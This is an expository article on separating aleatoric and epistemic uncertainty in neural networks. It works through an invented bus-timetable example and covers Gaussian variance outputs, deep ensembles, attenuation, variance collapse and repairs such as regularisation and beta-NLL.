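# Separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty in deep networks: variance outputs, deep ensembles, and where the split fails

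## Noise in the data and ignorance in the model

A neural network's prediction of a quantity can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty (from the Latin for dice), or "noise", arises when the quantity varies by chance, so that no predictor could determine it exactly from the same inputs. Epistemic uncertainty (from the Greek for knowledge), or "ignorance", arises when the network has had too few examples, or unsuitable ones, to learn what usually happens. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) traces the distinction to the time between Pascal and Laplace, when "probability" could mean either the stable frequency of an event or somebody's degree of belief in it. Risk engineers later adopted the two terms, and machine-learning researchers borrowed them in the 2010s.

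### A bus journey, and two definitions

Take a bus company that wants to predict how many minutes a journey will last from the hour at which it starts. For 8 a.m. the company holds 4,000 records. They average 42 minutes with a standard deviation of 9, because traffic and passenger numbers differ from one morning to the next. For 4 a.m. it holds three records: 19, 20 and 22 minutes. (The figures are invented.)

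Let the input x be the hour and the outcome y be the length of the journey. The records come from a true conditional distribution, p(y|x), which gives the proportions in which different lengths would occur if the bus set off at hour x again and again. It has a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), the average squared distance of the outcomes from that mean. If σ²(x) changes with x, the noise is heteroscedastic. Nobody observes p(y|x) directly, so a model supplies a predictive distribution in its place, such as a bell curve whose centre and width the model computes from the hour.

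Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread of outcomes that remains when the true distribution p(y|x) is known. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about what that distribution is, and more data or a better model could reduce it. In their widely followed survey, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate the difference by asking whether a coin will land head or tail and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Somebody who speaks no Swahili might put 50% on each answer in both cases, but a dictionary would resolve only the uncertainty about the word.

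The 4 a.m. records show how ignorance widens a prediction interval. If journey lengths at a given hour follow a bell curve, the textbook 95% interval for the next journey is the average of the records plus or minus t·s·√(1 + 1/n), where n is the number of records, s is their standard deviation, and t is a multiplier that grows as n shrinks. The 1 under the root accounts for noise in the next journey and the 1/n for error in the estimated mean, while t allows for error in s. At 8 a.m. the interval is 42 ± 17.6 minutes, and nearly all of that margin is noise. At 4 a.m. it is 20.3 ± 7.6 minutes. If the company knew for certain that night journeys average 20.3 minutes with a standard deviation of 1.5, the margin would be 3.0 minutes, so more than half of the actual margin comes from having only three records. Gruber and colleagues use the linear-regression version of this interval to point out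 that the contributions of noise and ignorance do not simply add up, even in a model this simple.

The size of the noise is also unknown. Three records this close together are compatible, at the same 95% level, with a true standard deviation anywhere from 0.8 to 9.6 minutes, so the 4 a.m. bus could be as erratic as the 8 a.m. one. Li makes the same point about wind loads on buildings in *Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty in Reliability Analysis*. The wind is random, but engineers learn its statistics from historical records, so their description of the randomness is itself epistemic.

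Scarce data is only one cause of epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman separate approximation uncertainty, the gap between the fitted model and the best model of its type, from model uncertainty, the gap between that best model and the truth. More data closes the first gap but not the second. A straight line fitted to journey length by hour will miss the rush-hour peaks however many journeys the company logs. Hüllermeier and Waegeman think that model uncertainty practically disappears for neural networks, because they are flexible enough to fit almost any curve. Gruber and colleagues reject this argument. They say it holds only if the model receives every relevant input, measured without error, and that many applications don't meet this condition.

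An out-of-distribution input, one unlike those the network trained on, is the extreme case. Suppose the company opens its first 2 a.m. service. No record covers it directly, so any interval the network produces is extrapolation. A good epistemic estimate should be large for this input, regardless of the aleatoric estimate.

Variance requires numerical outcomes. For categories such as "late" and "on time", the usual measure of spread is entropy, H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y), where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Entropy is 0.693 nats when the chance of "late" is 50%, 0.325 nats when it is 90%, and zero when the outcome is certain. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes aleatoric uncertainty as present whenever y has nonzero entropy given x.

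### Irreducible, given these inputs

Aleatoric uncertainty, which many authors define as the irreducible part, is irreducible only relative to a choice of inputs. A die roll is the standard example of chance, yet Gruber and colleagues note that someone who had measured the die's starting position and every rotation could predict the result. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, an often-cited article on engineering risk, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) define both terms relative to the modeller. An uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. They hold that the terms are unambiguous only "within the confines of a model of analysis".

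Adding the weather to the bus model makes this concrete. With the hour as the only input, the variance at 8 a.m. is 81 (the square of 9), and all of it counts as noise. Now let it rain on a third of mornings. Dry journeys average 38 minutes with a variance of 25, and wet ones average 50 with a variance of 97. The law of total variance divides the old figure, with z standing for the weather:

Var(y|x) = average over z of Var(y|x,z) + variance over z of the mean of y given x and z

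81 = 49 + 32

The 32 comes from the gap between wet and dry averages. It is noise to a company without weather data, but if the company could buy a rain gauge, the model could learn the gap, and the average noise would fall to 49.

On wet mornings, though, the variance is 97, higher than the 81 the company started with. The extra input has correctly raised the aleatoric uncertainty for these journeys, an increase that the average hides. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty in classifiers, gives a similar example in which a property looks almost certain not to sell. Adding the information that it is a penthouse on Park Avenue brings the predicted chance of a sale closer to one half. A new input can also increase epistemic uncertainty. If all three 4 a.m. records come from dry nights, the company now has no data on a wet 4 a.m. Hüllermeier and Waegeman state that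 more inputs generally reduce aleatoric uncertainty and increase epistemic uncertainty, because the model becomes harder to fit and needs more data.

"More data" needs a similar qualification, because it matters where the data come from. Another 4,000 rush-hour records would barely improve the 4 a.m. estimate. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) constructs a case in which no amount of data from the training source helps, but a single observation from elsewhere removes all the uncertainty. Because of such cases, some researchers doubt that two categories are enough. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) lists what must be fixed before "reducible" has an exact meaning: the loss, the learning method, and the policy for acquiring new data.

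### Scoring a predicted distribution

Nobody observes p(y|x), so a network can't be trained directly on the correct variance for 8 a.m. The data contain only single journeys, each with one length. The choice of penalty makes it possible to learn a whole distribution from such data.

A scoring rule S(P, y) assigns a penalty to a predicted distribution P when the outcome is y. S(P, Q) is the average penalty when a forecaster announces P and the outcomes follow Q. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, so announcing the true distribution never gives a higher average penalty than announcing another. It is strictly proper if equality holds only when P = Q. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, begin the history with Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a scoring method that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit.

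The negative log-likelihood (NLL), the usual training loss for networks that predict distributions, is the penalty −log P(y). It is large when the network has given a low probability to what then happened. Strict propriety takes one line to prove. The excess penalty for announcing P instead of Q is

S(P, Q) − S(Q, Q) = Σ Q(y) log [Q(y)/P(y)]

and because log t is at most t − 1, with equality only at t = 1, this sum cannot fall below zero and reaches zero only when P and Q agree everywhere. (It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another.) Suppose the bus is late on 70% of mornings. A forecaster who announces 70% pays 0.611 on average. Announcing 90% costs 0.765, and a noncommittal 50% costs 0.693.

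Penalties that look sensible can fail this test. Statisticians have compared models using the predictive model choice criterion, which adds the squared error of the predicted mean to the predicted variance and so penalizes both error and spread. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) shows that a forecaster does best under this criterion by stating the right mean with no spread, so a network trained on it would learn to report zero noise.

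For predictions that depend on an input x, Waghmare and Ziegel state that a strictly proper scoring rule gives the lowest average penalty over all pairs of x and y only when the predicted distribution equals p(y|x) at practically every x that occurs. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimising the NLL therefore yields the right mean and spread at each hour. With limited data the guarantee is weaker. If there are 4,000 rush-hour records and three from 4 a.m., those three contribute less than a thousandth of the terms in the loss, so a badly wrong variance at 4 a.m. may hardly change the total.

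Calibration is a separate check of whether stated probabilities or intervals agree with observed frequencies. About 90% of a network's 90% intervals should contain the outcome. Gneiting and Raftery pair calibration with sharpness, the concentration of the predictive distributions, because a forecaster can be calibrated simply by quoting the historical record. A company that issued the all-day spread of journey lengths for every hour would be calibrated over the day but would tell its passengers very little. Calibration also doesn't test the division into noise and ignorance, because an interval of a given width covers the outcome equally often whichever of the two produced the width.

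### Why two numbers

If a system has to answer at once, the source of its uncertainty may not matter, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman report that Bayesian statisticians often argue this way. The split becomes useful when the system can decline to answer, wait, or gather more information. At 8 a.m. another thousand records would not narrow the spread, so the company should allow wider margins in its timetable or buy a better sensor, such as a live traffic feed. At 4 a.m. a few more weeks of records would help a lot, and until then a dispatcher should check the prediction before anyone relies on it.

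The same reasoning applies to active learning, where a developer chooses which examples to pay people to label. Gruber and colleagues cite experiments by Nguyen and others in which choosing examples with high epistemic uncertainty worked better than choosing at random or by entropy. Adding examples with high aleatoric uncertainty did not help, as one would expect, because more labels do not make random outcomes more predictable.

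Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen give a further reason for separating the two, which machine-learning papers seldom mention, namely that ignorance makes errors correlated. Suppose the night journeys have a standard deviation of 1.5 minutes and the company's estimate of their mean is one minute too low. Over 100 nights, the noise produces a total error of about 15 minutes, because long and short journeys largely cancel, while the error in the mean adds up to 100 minutes. A planner who treated both as random variation would badly underestimate the risk to a whole season's schedule.

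A single predictive distribution cannot give separate values for noise and ignorance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a person who knows that a coin is fair with one who considers every possible bias equally likely. Both give heads a probability of one half, so their NLL on the next toss is the same. They differ in the range of biases they still consider possible, so estimating ignorance requires several candidate models. These usually come from a deep ensemble, which Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) rate as the gold standard in their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*.

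A deep ensemble for regression consists of several networks trained separately on the same data from different random starting weights. Each network outputs a mean and a variance for every input and is trained to minimize the negative log-likelihood (NLL). The average of the predicted variances is taken as the aleatoric uncertainty, and the spread of the predicted means as the epistemic uncertainty.

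## How a network learns the size of the noise

Let m(x) and v(x) be the mean and variance that one ensemble member predicts for an input x. The member learns both from the same recorded journey lengths, and the formula for the NLL shows how.

### The loss and its two gradients

The usual predictive distribution is a Gaussian, the familiar bell curve. The negative logarithm of its density, without a constant that has no effect on training, is

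L = ½ log v + (y − m)² / (2v)

A larger v shrinks the second term, the squared error divided by twice the variance. It also raises the first term, so a network can't lower its loss simply by predicting enormous noise. Suppose the squared errors of the company's 6 p.m. predictions average 64, a typical miss of about eight minutes. The average loss then depends on the predicted variance as follows:

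| Predicted variance v | ½ log v | Error term | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.39 | 2.00 | 3.39 |
| 64 | 2.08 | 0.50 | 2.58 |
| 256 | 2.77 | 0.13 | 2.90 |

Predicting a quarter of the best variance adds 0.81 to the loss, while predicting four times the best variance adds only 0.32.

Training adjusts the network's weights using the gradients, the rates at which the loss changes with each output:

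∂L/∂m = (m − y) / v

∂L/∂v = 1/(2v) − (y − m)²/(2v²) = [v − (y − m)²] / (2v²)

With m held fixed, the average of the second gradient over many journeys at the same hour is zero when v equals the average of (y − m)². It is negative below that value and positive above it, so the best variance is the average squared error. Suppose the network predicts 40 minutes with a variance of 64. If the bus takes 52 minutes, the squared error is 144, which is above 64, so the update raises v. If it takes 43 minutes, the squared error is 9, so the update lowers v.

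The method dates from 1994, when Nix and Weigend wrote in *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression* that maximising the likelihood "invents" a target for the variance output, and that the resulting weight update is equivalent to training a separate network to predict squared errors. The training data therefore don't need uncertainty labels.

Many datasets contain each input only once, so there is nothing to average at a single x. Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg (2019) point out in *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks* that the best variance estimate from one observation with a known mean is its squared error. This estimate is very poor. If the true variance is 64, half of all squared errors fall below 29. The method still works because a network's output usually changes smoothly with its input, so journeys starting at 5:50, 6:00 and 6:10 all shape the same region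 of v(x).

The average squared error also contains more than noise. With μ and σ² for the true mean and variance at an hour,

average of (y − m)² = σ² + (μ − m)²

An average squared error of 64 could come from noise with a variance of 64 and a correct predicted mean, or from noise with a variance of 39 and a predicted mean that is off by five minutes. The best v is 64 in both cases.

### Building a variance output

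A variance must be positive, but the last layer of a network can produce any number z. Nix and Weigend set v = e^z, which amounts to predicting the logarithm of the variance. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, do the same. With s = log v, the loss becomes

L = ½ e^(−s) (y − m)² + ½ s

They prefer this form because it avoids division by zero. Its gradient with respect to s is ½[1 − (y − m)²/v], which depends only on the ratio of squared error to variance, so the gradient is the same whether the company measures journeys in minutes or seconds. The log variance remains a common choice. *Heteroscedastic Neural Surrogate Modeling for Robust and Rapid Bayesian Inference* (2026), which trains a fast network to predict measurements of fusion plasma, uses a separate log variance for each channel of the predicted spectrum.

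The main alternative is the softplus function, v = log(1 + e^z), which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) used for their ensembles in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. For large z, it grows linearly instead of exponentially. At z = 10, the exponential gives a variance of about 22,000 and softplus gives about 10. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) uses a less common option, in which the networks output m/v and −1/(2v), meant to make training steadier.

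Most implementations also set a minimum variance, because if the predicted mean exactly equals a recorded outcome, the error term vanishes and ½ log v falls without limit as v approaches zero. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues add 10⁻⁶ to the variance. *GaussianNLLLoss*, the built-in version of the loss in the widely used software library PyTorch, replaces any variance below 10⁻⁶ with 10⁻⁶ by default. Gradients pass through this replacement unchanged, so a variance that has dropped below the minimum can still rise. These minimums only prevent numerical failure. If the company rescales its journey lengths so that their overall standard deviation, say 12 minutes, becomes 1, a variance of 10⁻⁶ corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.7 seconds.

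There is less agreement on how much of the network the two outputs should share. Nix and Weigend gave the variance output its own hidden layer, which received both the raw input and the features learned for the mean. They found that results were worse without this layer. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2023) observe in *Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks* that most developers now just add a second output to a shared network. They favour controlling the two parts separately, because regularisation (a penalty that keeps the fitted function smooth) should match the function being fitted, and the mean and the variance need not be equally smooth. For example, if noise is the same at every hour, the variance is a flat line however much the mean rises and falls.

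Whether the variance output uses a parallel network or a shared one seems to matter little for forecasting accuracy. *Halo* (Cataldo, 2026) added variance outputs to three networks that forecast electricity prices. For one of them, the average squared error over five markets was 0.2981 with two parallel networks and 0.2990 with a shared one. The original network, which had no variance output, had an error of 0.3095.

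The Gaussian itself is also a choice. Its penalty grows with the square of the error, so one broken-down bus can dominate the loss. The Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, gives a loss of log b + |y − m|/b, again without its constant. Its scale b plays the part of v, and the best b is the average absolute error. For a journey 40 minutes longer than predicted, when the predicted standard deviation is 8, the Gaussian error term is 12.5 and the Laplace one is 7.1. (A Laplace distribution has variance 2b², so b needs converting before anyone reports it as a variance.)

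Detlefsen and colleagues use a Student-t distribution because a variance estimated from only a few observations tends to be too low. Their network predicts an inverse-Gamma distribution over plausible variances instead of a single value, and averaging the Gaussian over that distribution produces the Student-t. The multiplier t widens the textbook interval for the three 4 a.m. journeys for the same reason. In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) compared such losses on 12 standard datasets. The Student-t was best or statistically tied for best on 10 of them by likelihood, but on only 5 by the accuracy of the predicted mean. A heavier-tailed distribution can therefore describe the outcomes better without making the predicted mean more accurate.

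### The 1994 experiments

Nix and Weigend first tested their method on artificial data, where they knew the noise variance. They drew 1,000 values of x between 0 and π/2, computed sin(3x)·sin(5x), and added Gaussian noise whose variance ranged from 0.02 to 1.02 depending on x. They trained the mean first, then the variance on squared errors from the held-out half of the data, and finally both together.

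On 100,000 fresh points, the average loss was 0.882 when the network assumed constant noise and 0.462 after the full procedure. Using the true mean and variance gave a loss of 0.441, so there was little room for improvement. The network's error bars were also close to the right width. 67.0% of errors fell within one predicted standard deviation and 94.6% within two, compared with 68.3% and 95.4% for an exact Gaussian. The correlation between the predicted standard deviations and the actual sizes of the errors was 0.548, close to the 0.584 obtained with the true standard deviations. Both correlations are modest because a single draw from a wide distribution often lands near its centre.

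Nix and Weigend's second experiment used real measurements of a laser's fluctuating intensity, from the Santa Fe Time Series Competition. The network predicted the next value from 25 past ones. They knew of only one source of noise, the rounding of each measurement to a whole number, which causes an error of at most 0.5. They therefore set the minimum variance to 0.25, the square of that maximum. A variance output that measured noise alone would have stayed near this minimum for every input.

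Instead, the predicted standard deviations ranged from 0.50 to 6.92. They were larger for patterns near the edge of the range the laser produced, and where the oscillation suddenly changed in strength. The network was predicting its own errors there, so hardly any of this spread counts as aleatoric uncertainty. Nix and Weigend described the output as the sum of system noise and "model misspecification", and used it to find where the model fitted badly. The predicted standard deviations were somewhat too small on new data, where 88.0% of errors fell within two of them, compared with 94.9% in training.

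The loss was the same in both experiments, but the experimenters knew different things. In the first, the mean was nearly right, so the remaining squared errors were nearly all noise. Someone who trains a network on ordinary data usually knows neither the true mean nor the true noise, so they cannot tell from v alone which situation applies.

### Attenuation

The variance output also changes how the network learns the mean, because the first gradient, (m − y)/v, divides each error by the predicted variance. A ten-minute error at 8 a.m., when the variance is 81, gives a gradient of 0.12. The same error late in the evening, when the variance might be 4, gives 2.5, about twenty times as much. Nix and Weigend called this "weighted regression". Kendall and Gal called it "learned attenuation", because the network learns from the data how much to reduce each example's influence.

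Weighting examples this way has a sound statistical basis. Suppose roadworks add the same delay at every hour, and the company estimates that delay from one rush-hour journey and one late-evening journey. It already knows the average journey time at both hours without the roadworks. The plain average of the two observed delays has a variance of 21.3. Weighting each delay by the inverse of its noise variance reduces this to 3.8. Sluijterman and colleagues report that, for linear models in general, taking the noise into account gives an estimate of the mean with lower variance.

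Kendall and Gal add that attenuation can reduce the effect of erroneous labels. This works only if the input indicates that the label is likely to be wrong. Because v depends on x and not on y, a mistyped record from a quiet hour gets the same high weight as the correct records around it.

They applied the idea to depth regression, which estimates the distance to the object in each pixel of a single photograph. Their network, a DenseNet (an image network in which each layer receives the outputs of earlier ones), produced a depth and a noise estimate for every pixel. They trained it with the Laplace version of the loss because they typically found that absolute errors worked better than squared ones in vision. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, they used Monte Carlo dropout, running each image through the network 50 times with random parts switched off. They used two datasets: Make3D, with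 400 training and 134 test images whose depths were measured by laser scanner, and NYUv2, which contains indoor scenes. The noise estimates were largest for distant objects, reflective surfaces and the edges where one object hides another, all of which are known to make depth estimation difficult.

Across depth regression and image segmentation (assigning a class to every pixel), Kendall and Gal reported gains of 1 to 3% over networks without uncertainty estimates, and credited them to attenuation. On Make3D, the noise output cut the average relative error from 0.167 to 0.149, but the root-mean-square error rose slightly, from 3.92 to 3.93. The two measures probably differ because a few large errors at distant points strongly affect the root-mean-square error, and attenuation gives those points less weight.

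Developers of much larger vision models still use the idea. *VGGT* (2025), a network with 1.2 billion parameters that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from photographs, predicts a weight c for each pixel. For a pixel with depth error e, the main part of its loss is c|e| − α log c, where α is a constant. With α = 1, this is the Laplace loss with c in place of 1/b. The full loss also penalises errors in how depth changes between neighbouring pixels. In *Uncertainty Quality of VGGT* (2026), Hillemann, Langendörfer and colleagues regard the full loss as a heuristic not derived from any likelihood. They also found the confidence values for the depth maps to be poor, as discarding the least confident points barely improved the reconstruction. Its successor, *VGGT-Ω* (2026), keeps the same kind of weighting for depth.

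Later tests do not show that adding a variance output generally improves accuracy. When Seitzer and colleagues trained a newer depth network on NYUv2, the root-mean-square error was 0.3854 with the Gaussian NLL and 0.3776 with plain squared error, so the variance output increased the error by about 2%. *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (2022) proposes, as a minimum standard, that adding a variance output should not increase the squared error of the mean, and such a result would fail that standard.

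In Cataldo's electricity forecasts, by contrast, learning the scale improved results in 28 of 30 comparisons and reduced the average squared error by 2.6 to 16.5%, depending on the network. However, the Gaussian versions used a modified loss that weakens the attenuation. Cataldo notes that the earlier negative results came from smaller networks, none of them built for forecasting time series, but does not settle when learning the scale should help.

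Seitzer and colleagues offer a partial answer. Reducing an example's weight is reasonable if its outcome is truly unpredictable, but if the network just hasn't learned to predict it yet, reducing the weight slows the learning that would lower the error.

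## Why variance outputs train badly, and the repairs

Training a network to predict a mean and a variance together has three known problems. The network learns slowly wherever the predicted variance is large. It may also fit its training data so closely that its predicted variances shrink to zero. Finally, the shared layers may learn features that suit the mean but leave out what the variance depends on. Each problem has its own repairs, and a repair for one can leave another in place or make it worse.

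### Variances that shrink to zero

The loss is lowest when the predicted variance v equals the average squared error, and a large network can reduce the squared errors on its training data to zero. If the three 4 a.m. buses left at 4:00, 4:05 and 4:10, a flexible enough curve can pass through all three journey lengths exactly. The loss on these records is then just ½ log v, so training keeps lowering v. The next table compares the loss on one of these records with the loss on a later journey whose length the network gets wrong by 1.5 minutes.

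| Predicted variance | Loss on a fitted record | Loss on the later journey |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | −2.30 | 110 |
| 0.000001 | −6.91 | about 1.1 million |

The usual repair is regularisation. Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, studied it using one network for the mean and another for the precision, 1/v. Their objective penalises large weights in both:

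ρ · NLL + (1 − ρ) · [γ · (squared weights of the mean network) + (1 − γ) · (squared weights of the precision network)]

Both ρ and γ lie between 0 and 1. A larger ρ puts more emphasis on fitting the data, and a larger γ moves more of the penalty onto the mean network. Wong-Toi and colleagues trained networks over a grid of the two settings and arranged the results in a phase diagram, by analogy with a physicist's map of when a substance is solid, liquid or gas. It has five regions:

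| Setting | Predicted mean | Predicted variance |
|---|---|---|
| ρ near 0 | Constant | Constant |
| Penalty mostly on the mean | Flat, misses the pattern | Adapts to the remaining errors |
| Precision network almost unpenalised | Doesn't overfit | Matches each training error exactly |
| ρ near 1, or γ near 0 | Passes through the training points | Close to zero |
| A region between these | Follows the pattern | Follows the noise |

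When regularisation is weak, there is a sharp boundary between a mean that fits every point and a flat mean. A very small penalty on the mean network can make the model treat nearly all variation as noise.

To check that this map doesn't depend on a particular type of network, Wong-Toi and colleagues replaced both networks with arbitrary smooth functions and penalised their steepness instead of their weights. The best functions then have to satisfy two equations, and the one for the variance is

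(y − m)² = v + 4 · [(1 − ρ)/ρ] · (1 − γ) · (curvature of 1/v) / p(x)

where p(x) is the density of the training data at x. If the precision has no penalty, the last term vanishes and v equals the squared error of each individual record. Because the penalty term contains a division by p(x), smoothing is stronger where data are scarce. With the same ρ and γ, the bus company's variance curve would be much stiffer at 4 a.m. than at 8 a.m. Numerical solutions of these equations gave a map with the same layout as the one from trained networks, although the networks' boundaries were sharper.

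Wong-Toi and colleagues argue that the line ρ = 1 − γ always crosses the useful region, so a developer who wants to try 20 values of each setting can train 20 models along the line instead of 400. A follow-up, *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues, 2025), proves that the objective has no finite minimum if only one of the mean and variance functions is penalised, or if neither is. If only the variance has a smoothness penalty, the mean can pass through every record while the variance shrinks by the same amount everywhere and so stays perfectly smooth. If only the mean has one, its curve will probably still pass exactly through some record, and the variance can collapse there. The follow-up also reports that repeated runs with the same settings varied substantially, so one good run along the line is weak evidence that its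 settings are good.

In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) question whether regularising the mean is the right approach. Tuning the penalties often takes too much computation for large models. Very large networks also often predict new data better after they have begun to fit every training point, so a penalty that prevents such a fit could make the mean worse. The researchers prefer to leave the mean alone and fit the variance on held-out data, as Nix and Weigend did in the middle stage of their 1994 procedure. The mean was not fitted to those data, so its errors on them resemble its errors on new data.

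The simplest version multiplies every predicted variance by one constant, c. The average NLL on the held-out records is lowest when

c = average of (y − m)² / v

If held-out errors are typically ten times the predicted standard deviation, c is about 100. Jordahn and colleagues tested this rescaling on QM9, a collection of small molecules with computed physical properties. They used 110,000 molecules for training, 10,000 as held-out data and 10,381 for testing. For one property, the internal energy at absolute zero, a network trained with the ordinary NLL had a test NLL of 28.5 before rescaling and −2.93 after. Networks trained with three modified losses, described below, had test NLLs between 20 and 30 before rescaling and improved by similar amounts.

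One constant can help this much because the molecules' variances were often in roughly the same order as their errors, and only the overall scale was wrong. Isotonic regression, a more flexible correction that can replace the variances with any values that keep their order, generally did no better. On age estimation from photographs, it overfitted the held-out data and raised the ordinary method's NLL from 3.37 to 3.86.

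Rescaling made much less difference on two tabular datasets, California house prices and song release years. Jordahn and colleagues stopped training when the predicted mean's error on held-out data stopped falling. On these datasets that happened early, probably before the network could fit every record. Variance overfitting is therefore mainly a problem for large networks trained for a long time.

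### Regions that the network stops learning

A large predicted variance can also harm training, because it shrinks the gradient for the mean, (m − y)/v. Suppose a network misses one journey by 2 minutes and another by 0.1 minutes, and predicts variances equal to the squared errors, 4 and 0.01. The gradient is 2/4 = 0.5 for the large error and 0.1/0.01 = 10 for the small one, so the journey that the network already predicts well has twenty times as much influence on the next update. Under squared error, the gradients would be 2 and 0.1.

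When the variance matches the squared error, the gradient with respect to the predicted mean m has size 1/|y − m|, so points with larger errors have less influence. Seitzer and colleagues describe the result as "rich get richer", because as the network improves in one region, its predicted variance falls there and the region gains even more weight relative to the others. The true mean still gives the lowest loss, but training may take impractically long to reach it.

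Seitzer and colleagues demonstrate the problem on an easy curve, y = 0.4 sin(2πx), with Gaussian noise whose standard deviation is only 0.01. A network trained on squared error fitted the curve in 100,000 updates. With the negative log-likelihood (NLL), part of the curve was still unfitted after 10 million. The network first learned roughly the best straight line, with a variance that matched the leftover errors. This fit was stable because errors above and below the line cancelled out. The network then began to fit the curve from the left, and its predicted variance dropped there. Where a network still predicts zero, the average squared error over a full cycle is 0.08, or 800 times the noise variance, so a fitted point can have 800 times the weight of an unfitted one. Seitzer and colleagues also describe this effect in terms of sampling. Training with the NLL updates the mean as if it used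 squared error but drew each example with a probability proportional to 1/v, where v is the predicted variance. For points in the unfitted region, that probability fell to about 10⁻⁵, compared with 10⁻³ under equal sampling.

Their repair, β-NLL, multiplies each example's loss by a power of its own predicted variance:

L = [v^β] · [½ log v + (y − m)²/(2v)]

The software treats the factor v^β as a fixed number when it computes gradients. Without that step the method would fail. With β = 1, for example, the loss would become ½ v log v + ½(y − m)², which is lowest at v = 1/e ≈ 0.37 whatever the error, so the network would learn the same variance for every input. With the factor held fixed, the gradients are

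∂L/∂m = (m − y) / v^(1−β)

∂L/∂v = [v − (y − m)²] / (2v^(2−β))

The variance gradient is still zero on average when v equals the average squared error, so the best variance doesn't change. The mean gradient is the ordinary NLL gradient when β = 0 and the squared-error gradient when β = 1. At β = 0.5, it divides the error by the standard deviation, so the two journeys have equal influence (2/2 = 1 and 0.1/0.1 = 1).

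Seitzer and colleagues tested the loss on a simulated robot arm that picks up and moves objects. The network used the current state and the arm's next action to predict how an object would move. The table shows the robot results alongside the gradients for the two journeys. A higher log-likelihood is better.

| β | Gradient, error of 2 | Gradient, error of 0.1 | Robot error (root mean square) | Robot log-likelihood |
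|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary NLL) | 0.5 | 10 | 0.00163 | 18.7 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.00096 | 24.7 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.00102 | 21.3 |

Plain squared error gave 0.00103, so β = 0.5 slightly improved on a network with no variance output. In a simpler task with a sliding object, β = 0.5 cut the error from 0.0192 to 0.0064. The network trained with the ordinary NLL had effectively ignored some examples by predicting a high variance for them. Seitzer and colleagues examined these examples and found that they were the most important ones to predict correctly, because they captured the physical interactions.

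Elsewhere the gains were smaller. On 12 standard datasets, training with squared error gave the most accurate mean, or statistically tied for it, on all 12, while β = 0.5 did so on 7 and the ordinary NLL on 5. In depth estimation, β = 0.5 removed most of the 2% penalty for having a variance output, but the log-likelihood fell from −4.52 to −7.50. On the robot data, a Student-t loss gave a better log-likelihood, 30.4, but a larger error, 0.00117. Seitzer and colleagues conclude that no single loss suits every task.

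Wong-Toi and colleagues report much worse results for β-NLL in their 2023 comparison. On a dataset about yacht drag, their search along the diagonal gave a mean squared error of 0.01 and β-NLL gave about 340. The outcomes are scaled to a variance of 1, so always predicting the average would score about 1. *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* reports a root-mean-square error of 0.0226 for β-NLL on the same scaled dataset, with a somewhat smaller network. The figure of 340 probably comes from training runs that diverged, which suggests that β-NLL can be unstable in a large network without a penalty. Such instability would be expected, because the loss does nothing to stop variances from collapsing.

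A second repair changes what the network outputs. Immer and colleagues proposed training on the natural parameters of the Gaussian, η₁ = m/v and η₂ = −1/(2v). A causal-inference paper, *On the Identifiability and Estimation of Causal Location-Scale Noise Models* (2022), keeps η₂ negative by setting it to −½e^z, where z is the network's raw output. In these terms the NLL becomes, without its constant,

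L = −η₁y − η₂y² − η₁²/(4η₂) − ½ log(−2η₂)

and its gradients are m − y for η₁ and m² + v − y² for η₂. Neither contains a division by v, so a large predicted variance no longer shrinks the training signal directly. However, the predicted mean is −η₁/(2η₂), so each update to the variance also moves the mean.

The evidence for natural parameters is mixed. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025), a particle-physics paper, found that natural parameters gave a much narrower spread of results than the ordinary NLL. On noise-free data, the ordinary NLL gave the most accurate predictions, followed by squared error and then natural parameters. On noisy data, the two likelihood losses performed about equally well and squared error was worse.

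Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Homoscedasticity*, go further than β-NLL and give uncertain examples extra weight. They work on imbalanced data, such as photographs for age estimation in which very few people are old. Their loss for the mean is

(1 + w√v) · ½(y − m)²

where w is larger for rarer ages and v again counts as a fixed number. A separate term trains the variance. For ages with fewer than 20 training photographs, the average error fell from 13.4 years with squared error to 10.8, and to 9.9 with a further term that organises the learned features. For ages with more than 100 photographs, it rose slightly, from 6.74 to 6.98. The main comparisons use squared error as the baseline, so they don't show how much harm the ordinary NLL would have done. This weighting also assumes that a high variance means the example is difficult. If the bus company applied it to 8 a.m. journeys,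 where most of the error is noise, the least informative records would have the most influence.

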